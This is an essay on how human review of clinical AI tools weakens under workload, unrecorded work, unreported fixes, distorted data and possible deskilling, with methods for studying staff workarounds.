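
### How review shrinks as volume grows

Suppose 5% of a tool's outputs contain an error, and a close review catches 90% of those errors. If every output gets a close review, 0.5% of outputs (5% × 10%) still contain an error afterward.

Now suppose that only 40% of outputs get a close review and the reviewer skims the rest, catching 30% of the errors in them. The share of outputs with an undetected error is

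5% × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 5% × 0.46 = 2.3%

The tool is as accurate as before, but 4.6 times as many errors get through. To bring the rate of missed errors back to 0.5% without more reviewing, the vendor would have to cut the tool's error rate from 5% to about 1.1%.

A reviewer can slip from the first situation into the second without becoming careless. Suppose a close review takes four minutes, a skim takes forty seconds, and she has 400 minutes a day. She can review 100 outputs closely. If the number of outputs rises and her hours stay the same, she has to skim more of them:

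| Outputs a day | Reviewed closely | Outputs with an undetected error | Undetected errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 40% | 2.3% | 4.6 |
| 300 | 20% | 2.9% | 8.7 |
| 600 | 0% | 3.5% | 21 |

When the volume doubles, undetected errors rise about ninefold, because there are more errors and she catches a smaller share of them. A hazard log that contains only "reviewer checks output" would be the same for all four rows.

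The 2.3% figure assumes that errors are as common in the outputs she skims as in those she reviews closely. If she can tell which outputs are risky, she will miss fewer errors. For example, if the 40% she reviews closely contain 80% of the errors, only 1.1% of outputs will have an undetected error. If most errors are in outputs that look routine, and she skims those, the share will be higher than 2.3%.

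The catch rates are also assumptions, and actual rates can be much lower, as Anthropic's test with planted commands showed. There is also some direct evidence that review shrinks. At the software company studied in He et al., people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as the number of requests grew.

### Work that can be cut without anyone noticing

The original plan for Sepsis Watch at Duke did not include the nurses' chart reading, and the hospital's weekly reports did not count it. If a safety analysis attributes the tool's safety to the nurse's phone call to the doctor, the chart reading may be the actual cause.

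Suppose a manager who knows only the original plan gives the nurses another ward to cover. The nurses still phone about every red card, so the control in the log is still in place, but they no longer have time to check the charts. Doctors get more calls about patients who obviously don't have sepsis, and start to dismiss the calls. The manager has changed neither the software nor the procedure, so nobody has an obvious reason to reopen the hazard analysis.

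DCB0160 gives hospitals a chance to prevent this, because adopters have to think about how they will deploy and use the technology, according to the NHS. But adopters can only assess work they know about, and staff often do work they don't mention. The focus groups NHS England held in 2025 to review the two standards called for better guidance on resources and stronger monitoring after a system goes live.

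### Repaired failures

When a worker corrects a tool's error, no harm follows, so she has little reason to file a report. A vendor or manager who counts incident reports will then think the tool is safer than it is.

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of which contain errors. Staff review everything closely and catch 450 of the errors. They file no reports on the errors they catch and 10 reports on the 50 that get through. A manager who divides the 10 reports by the 10,000 outputs gets an error rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 5%.

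The manager could conclude from that figure that the tool is reliable enough to need less checking. If close review falls to 40% of outputs, 230 errors get through and the reports rise to 46. The manager may then suspect that the vendor has made the tool worse, even though it hasn't changed.

The reporting duties in Article 26 don't fully solve this problem. Deployers must notify the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, or if they identify a serious incident. An error that a nurse catches in time is not a serious incident, and a single such error may not seem to present a risk. Deployers must also monitor the system and pass on relevant information to the provider, which could include corrected errors, but only if someone has recorded them. Good decisions by Allegheny County's call screeners, for example, did not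 expose the software fault behind the wrong scores.

### Distorted data

Vendors and hospitals use data from a tool in service to check how well it works, and sometimes to retrain it. But its users influence those data, partly by doing their jobs well.

Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse without treatment. Nurses and doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of those cases. The records show that only 10 of the 100 patients got worse, so the model seems to have been right 10% of the time instead of 40%. If a developer retrained the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, it would learn to rate such patients as low risk and might fail to raise alerts for similar patients in the future.

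Workarounds can distort the data in other ways. In the hypothetical ward, the nurse's retyped readings make it look as though a patient's blood pressure stayed the same for an hour. When staff choose not to use a tool in some cases, they leave gaps in the data. Google's eye-screening study, for example, lacks data on patients whom some Thai nurses discouraged from joining.

Overrides cause problems if a developer treats them all as corrections. A doctor may override a recommendation for intensive care because it is wrong, because the patient refuses the treatment, or because no bed is free. If the software records only the override and not the reason, a model trained on her decisions may learn that patients don't need intensive care on nights when the unit is full.

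Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative. The requirement may help with retyped readings, but it doesn't address the effect of successful treatment on outcomes. None of the field studies traced a retrained model's errors to data of this kind, so how often such errors occur is unknown.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

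A reviewer can catch what a tool misses only if she can do some of the task herself. If using the tool weakens that ability, review becomes less effective as people rely on the tool. In the earlier example, a fall in the catch rate for close review from 90% to 80% would double the undetected errors, from 0.5% to 1%. The loss of skill would matter even more on a day when the tool was out of service.

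The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres were in a randomized trial, so the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. This let the researchers compare colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

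| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years in practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

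If they are right, many trials may have exaggerated the tool's benefit. In the later period, the tool seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But detection with the tool was no better than before it arrived and may have been slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance. A trial in which the same doctors work with and without AI can't reveal this, because it has no group unaffected by the tool. A study of American veterans' hospitals avoids the problem by comparing doctors at 42 facilities that had the tool with doctors at 97 control facilities. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose significantly with the tool in this study, which covered over 334,000 colonoscopies. A drop in the control group's unaided skill is unlikely to explain that result.

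Critics of the Polish study point to other changes at the centres. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas with or without AI. The increase was probably larger, since the researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture.

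Osmani also doubts that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. He thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Some of the study's other results are reasons for caution. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed about the same. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck.

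A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using the AI tool. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, this final rate was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

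The two results are compatible if doctors are less attentive while switching between AI and non-AI days and recover once the tool is gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors is roughly compatible with a fall from 28% to 23%, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase.

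*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the Polish study in design, because doctors at a single hospital used rooms with and without the tool over the same three years. Their detection without AI did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the team included developers of the tool. It also contrasts the result with the Polish decline, which it wrongly describes as occurring "especially among less experienced endoscopists". The Polish study had no inexperienced doctors. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a small loss caused by the tool.

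On balance, the evidence for a permanent loss of skill is weak. A temporary drop in attention on days without AI is plausible, and the fact that it is temporary doesn't help a patient examined on such a day. In their reply to critics, the Polish researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for better trials.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI may shift their attention from spotting polyps to tasks such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the tool switched off.

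### What good analysis and monitoring can cover

Supporters of the standards can reply that a competent team could foresee all these hazards. ISO 14971 and Article 14 both cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that an overloaded reviewer will skim. Monitoring after launch should catch whatever the team missed. If the supporters are right, the problem is poor analyses, not the standards.

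This has worked in several cases. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling in a 2019 guideline, six years before the Polish results appeared. The Norwegian researchers used their country's existing colonoscopy register, which links each result to a doctor, so hospitals with similar records could watch for a decline in unaided detection without setting up a new system. Duke's hospital made the nurses' chart reading an official step, so a later safety analysis could include it. Anthropic used data about manual approvals when it made automatic checking the default for its coding agent on several plans.

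In all of these cases, somebody already suspected the problem or had data that showed it. The same approach should work for growing volume, since a hospital can count alerts and staff hours and repeat the arithmetic above whenever either changes. Developers can also anticipate that treatment will distort the outcomes they use for retraining. Unrecorded labour and repaired failures are harder to cover because the usual monitoring data, such as incident reports and complaints, leave them out.

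A manufacturer's analysis also has limits. The manufacturer can test a sepsis alert with nurses in a realistic simulation, but it can't know that one hospital will later halve its night staff. Only the hospital can reassess the risk when that happens. NHS England's focus groups listed AI governance and monitoring among the gaps in the current standards.

A hospital could make its hazard log more useful by recording the conditions each control depends on. An entry could read "nurse assesses patient within fifteen minutes, for up to four alerts an hour" instead of "nurse assesses patient". If five alerts then arrived at once, staff could tell that the control had failed, even if all five patients were unharmed.

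## How to observe the way people actually work around AI tools

Before a hospital can record in its hazard log how many alerts a nurse can handle, it has to find out what she does with them. Asking her isn't enough, because people may not notice their own workarounds or may expect punishment for them. Watching her may not be enough either, because people may change what they do when observed. The most detailed attempts to overcome these problems come from studies of hospital record systems rather than AI tools, but the same techniques should work for both.

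### What interviews and observation miss

Once everyone on a ward shares a habit, it no longer looks like a departure from the rules. In their 2013 review, Debono and colleagues noted that clinicians sometimes treat a workaround as normal practice without realising it is one. A nurse can therefore sincerely deny using workarounds.

Other workers know they use workarounds but keep quiet about them. In the Australian study of electronic medicine charts by Debono and colleagues, nurses lowered their voices and began with phrases such as "I don't know if I should be telling you this". One nurse claimed in an interview never to use workarounds, although the researcher had watched that nurse use them. In a group discussion with senior staff, the same nurse agreed that workarounds were a normal part of the job.

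Blijleven, Koelemeijer and Jaspers (2017) planned to watch staff at a Dutch university hospital before interviewing them. In their study plan, *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage*, they expected, but had not shown, that interviews would miss a lot, because people have little interest in revealing a workaround when managers could hold them accountable for it.

Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, found almost the reverse. They identified 11 lasting workarounds at a Dutch hospital, such as closing pop-up warnings without reading them. All 11 came up in interviews, but the researchers observed only four. They observed for under seven hours across six sessions, none of which followed a nurse, so they were unlikely to see rare habits or nurses' habits.

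The interviews had gaps too. None of the physicians admitted sharing login details, but five support staff said it happened. Boonstra and colleagues suspect that people left out other workarounds, or did not recognise them as such. People may find it easier to describe a colleague's workaround than their own, so an interviewer should ask about both.

Being watched can also make people follow the rules for a day, as the restaurant crew did when someone came to check on the scheduling system. The researcher in the Australian study visited the wards several times before collecting any data, and stayed long enough for nurses to get used to being observed. Blijleven's team planned to tell staff that it was studying the software, not the person using it. Neither team measured how much these precautions helped.

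### Watching a shift, then asking about it

Observers need to know a procedure before they can recognise a departure from it. Debono and colleagues first mapped the prescribed steps at each hospital, using policy documents, training sessions and advice from the people who had introduced the software. When a nurse did something different, the researchers asked about it before deciding whether it was a workaround. Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method can be used to describe prescribed and actual work in the same form, setting out what each step needs, what it produces and what controls it.

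In shadowing, the observer follows one person, notes what she does and when, and interviews her soon afterwards. The questions should be about particular moments. "You looked at the oxygen probe before you opened the chart. What were you checking?" is easier to answer than "Do you use workarounds?" and doesn't sound like an accusation.

Shadowing can explain results that measurements alone cannot. *Studying technology use as social practice* (Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst, 2011) describes a children's hospital where the death rate rose from 2.80% to 6.57% after a computerised ordering system arrived. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the system caused the rise, but the researchers' description of the work suggests how it could have. Doctors used to order drugs while a sick child was still on the way. With the new system, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered,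 and each order took a minute or two instead of a few seconds.

The method is slow. Blijleven's plan allowed four to six hours of observation for each person in outpatient clinics, plus an hour's interview. Observers can also miss things. The Australian study had one observer, who sometimes couldn't hear what nurses and patients said and may not have seen what nurses did in secret. A nurse who reads an alert and decides to ignore it may give no outward sign, so the interview has to take place while she still remembers the decision.

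### Walking through a task and recalling an incident

A walk-through takes less effort. The researcher asks someone to do a task at her own desk and explain each step. In Blijleven's plan, doctors were to do this for one to two hours while preparing for appointments, when no patient was present and the observer could interrupt. For an alert tool, a researcher could bring five old alerts with the names removed and ask a nurse to deal with each one, using whatever notes or lists she keeps in her pocket.

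The weakness of this method is that the worker has nothing else to do at the time. A nurse with one alert and a patient listener may check everything, as her training course describes. The researcher can get closer to a real shift by asking what she would leave out if three more alerts arrived, but her answer is still a prediction.

In a critical-incident interview, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954, the interviewer asks about one real occasion when the tool helped or hindered. The interviewer goes through the event in order, asking what the person noticed first, what she knew then, what else she considered, and what she did. The interviewer waits until after this account to ask whether she usually worked this way. An interview may take an hour, so a researcher can cover several years of rare events in a week.

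People remember dramatic events, though, and hindsight can distort their accounts. They are unlikely to mention routine work, such as straightening a probe every night. Asking about near misses can reveal failures that somebody fixed in time.

### Recording the screen

A recording lets researchers rewatch a moment and check one another's interpretations. For *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues, 2017), the Dutch team carried out its plan by placing a small camera facing the monitor. They collected about 200 hours of material, including interviews, from 47 physicians, nurses and clerks. One researcher transcribed it and marked possible workarounds, and two others checked the marked passages. Coders then labelled each workaround with a reason, such as software that required information neither the user nor the patient had.

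Two coders labelled the same 25% of the transcripts. According to the plan, their reliability of 0.72 measures how consistently they chose the same labels when working alone, and their agreement of 0.93 measures how well they could settle their differences by discussion. The reliability figure is the better guide to the remaining transcripts, because only one coder labelled each of them.

In their experiment with software forms, Zaheri and colleagues recorded keystrokes and clicks. They measured the extra effort a workaround took by comparing the time a participant spent on each difficult record with that person's usual time. One researcher labelled the workarounds and another reviewed the labels. This is faster than having two people label everything separately, but a reviewer who has seen the first label may be more inclined to accept it.

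Labelling the recordings takes the most work. If each hour of recording takes four hours to transcribe and label, 200 hours will take one person about five months. A camera pointed at a screen also misses everything that happens elsewhere. At Duke, it would have recorded a nurse moving a card on the tablet but not how she persuaded the doctor. METR's recordings of programmers had the same limit.

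### Comparing logs with the intended process

Software can compare thousands of cases with the written procedure. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021) calls this conformance checking, which means measuring how far the events in a log deviate from a model of the process. For an alert tool, each alert would be one case. The researcher collects every event connected with each alert, puts them in time order, and lists the cases where a step is missing, late or out of order. Then she asks staff what happened in some of them.

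The log needs cleaning first because it doesn't show the order of events that share a timestamp. A researcher who sorts them arbitrarily may find departures from the procedure that never happened. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) analysed 1,820 patient stays in which several events often had the same timestamp. Its treatment of these events reduced the log by a third.

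The more serious problem is that people can enter false information in the right order. A nurse told Boonstra's team that when she emptied a catheter bag at 11 pm, she recorded it as 9.59 pm, because the system closed the day at 10 pm. A conformance check would have found nothing wrong. It would also miss anything staff did not record electronically. At six British breast-screening centres, according to Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst, staff supplemented the formal checks with handwritten notes on the paper report forms.

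### Coding transcripts with a language model

Interviews and observations produce far more text than a small team can read closely. Researchers usually code it, which means attaching a label such as "informal check" to each relevant passage. A language model can do part of this if people test it first. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that researchers tried on 72 interviews with mathematics teachers. They used 12 transcripts to develop the instructions, then tested the model on the other 60 by comparing its codes with codes that people had agreed on. Running the model several times on the same text helped them find decisions that changed between runs, which a person could then review.

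A model can make the same mistake every time, so people should also check a random sample of the answers that stay the same. How much they need to check depends on the task. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) cites a comparison by Hill and colleagues in which models did no worse than people at applying existing codes to healthcare discussions, but the models were less consistent when the analysis required interpreting tone and context. For example, a nurse's "we always check, obviously" could be coded as "informal check" or "joke", depending on the tone.

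Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Trait Analysis*, had a model and two people score students' conversations with an AI tutor for ten kinds of behaviour. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.447 between the two people, but only 0.225 between the model and one of them and 0.340 between the model and the other. The model also gave higher scores than either person. The test covered only ten conversations, and the model was small, so a larger one might do better. But if two people agree only moderately, the behaviours need clearer definitions before anyone has a model score them.

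Preparing the text takes time, even if the computing is cheap. The neurorehabilitation team removed identifying details by hand before using Microsoft 365 Copilot. A model also can't find a workaround that nobody mentioned.

### How many shifts to watch

Suppose a practice occurs in a proportion *p* of shifts, and an observer watches *n* shifts. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

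If a practice occurs in 2% of shifts, an observer who watches 30 shifts has a 45% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98³⁰). For a 95% chance, the observer has to watch about 149 shifts, which is nearly 1,200 hours if a shift lasts eight hours.

| Share of shifts with the practice | Chance of seeing it in 30 shifts | Shifts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
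| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

These figures assume that shifts are independent and that the observer notices the practice whenever it occurs. If nurses hide it half the time, a practice that occurs in 2% of shifts is as hard to find as one that occurs in 1%. If only one nurse does it, even 149 shifts with her colleagues won't reveal it.

Choosing the right shifts can greatly reduce the number an observer needs to watch. Suppose the practice occurs only when several alerts arrive together. If that happens in one shift in ten, and the practice occurs in a fifth of those busy shifts, it still occurs in 2% of all shifts. But an observer who could pick out the busy shifts would need to watch only 14 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. Those 14 shifts can't show how common the practice is overall, unless the hospital also knows how many shifts are busy.

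The Australian study covered 44 morning, 35 evening and 12 night shifts, some only in part. A habit that occurred only at night, in 10% of night shifts, would have had a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 12 full night shifts. Not seeing a habit in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't occur.

### A study plan for a hospital alert tool

The ward invented at the start had a model that warned of patients getting worse. Two researchers who don't report to its managers could study the use of that model over about six months:

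1. They agree in writing with the hospital and staff representatives who will see which data, and get the study's ethics approval.
2. They map the written procedure from the vendor's instructions, the training course, the hazard log and the oversight policy. If two documents conflict, they record both versions.
3. They visit the ward without taking notes until staff are used to them.
4. They walk through five old alerts with each of eight nurses, and add any unofficial steps to a second map.
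5. They shadow 30 shifts, at least half of them at night, and interview each nurse about what they saw before her next shift. If the doctors agree, a camera records the screen where they review recommendations.
6. They hold critical-incident interviews with ten people, including doctors and the rapid-response team, and ask what colleagues do as well.
7. They search the log of every shift in the six months for traces of the practices they have seen or heard about.
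8. Two people code a sample of the transcripts separately. A model applies the agreed codes to the rest, and people check its unstable answers and a random sample of the others.
9. They show the results to the nurses, who can correct them before managers see anything.

The log search comes late because the researchers won't know what to look for until they have watched the work. The comparison with the written procedure might then include these entries:

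| Written procedure | Event log | Observation and interview |
|---|---|---|
| Enter new observations within 15 minutes | Entered after two minutes | The nurse retyped old readings to open the drug chart |
| Open every alert | Two alerts unopened | Night staff leave alerts for dying patients unread |
| Assess the patient | No sign of how | The nurse found a loose oxygen probe |

The first row would have passed a conformance check. Once the researchers have seen it happen, they can search all the shifts for sets of readings identical to the previous set. That gives them a rough count of a practice they might have seen only once in 30 shifts. Some matches will come from patients whose condition hasn't changed, so the researchers need to look at a few in detail. The loose probe leaves nothing to search for, so they have to rely on what they saw and what nurses told them.

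Participants need protection from the start. Blijleven and colleagues planned to get consent from patients as well as staff, blur patients' names in the recordings, and store the recordings on an encrypted drive that would erase itself after repeated wrong passwords. If a workaround posed a serious and direct threat, the observer would first ask the reason for it and later tell the person about the possible error. That is too slow for a study on a ward. An observer who sees a nurse about to give the wrong dose should stop her at once, and staff should know in advance that observers will step in.

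Researchers should be careful about promising anonymity, because removing names isn't always enough. When a ward has only two nurses and a charge nurse on at night, a report that "a night nurse retyped readings in March" may identify her to everyone on the ward. Researchers should combine months or wards until no description fits only a few people. They should also tell participants that confidentiality has limits, since a court or a professional regulator may be able to demand the records.

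### When study becomes surveillance

The event log is the hardest part of the plan to defend. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* points out that hospital information systems record which member of staff did what. A manager can therefore use the same search as the researchers to count one nurse's departures from procedure. Critics can fairly call such a study surveillance, whatever the researchers intend.

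If nurses learn that the hospital searches for identical readings, those who still have no blood-pressure monitor may change one digit when they retype an earlier reading. The search would then find fewer retyped readings, but the model would receive false data just as often, and that data would be harder to detect. Brayne and Christin found similar responses to monitoring among police officers and court staff.

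The case for using the logs is that the hospital already keeps them, patients have an interest in what they contain, and without them a practice that occurs in 2% of shifts may go unnoticed until it harms someone. Interviews also carry risk, because a nurse who describes a colleague's shared password reveals information about that colleague.

How staff respond probably depends on what happened to the last person who was caught. A promise not to punish anyone therefore means little unless the hospital makes it hard to break. Someone outside the ward's management could replace staff names with random codes before the researchers get the log, and destroy the key afterwards. The researchers could still tell whether forty retyped readings came from one nurse, which suggests a need for training, or from twenty, which suggests a shortage of monitors. Managers would see only totals. Scores from a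 language model should stay out of personnel files, and Ikram and colleagues warn against using their own scores to evaluate employees without further validation.

However, no hospital can promise to overlook everything. Debono and colleagues suggest sorting policies by colour in advance. Staff could work around a green policy if this helped and they guarded against any new risk. They could work around an orange one with a senior colleague's guidance, but never a red one. Debono and colleagues propose this as a way to manage workarounds and have not tested it. It could also make staff more willing to talk, because they would know which workarounds could get them into trouble if they admitted to them. Red policies would remain difficult to study. If the rule against sharing passwords were red, physicians would have as much reason as before to deny breaking it.
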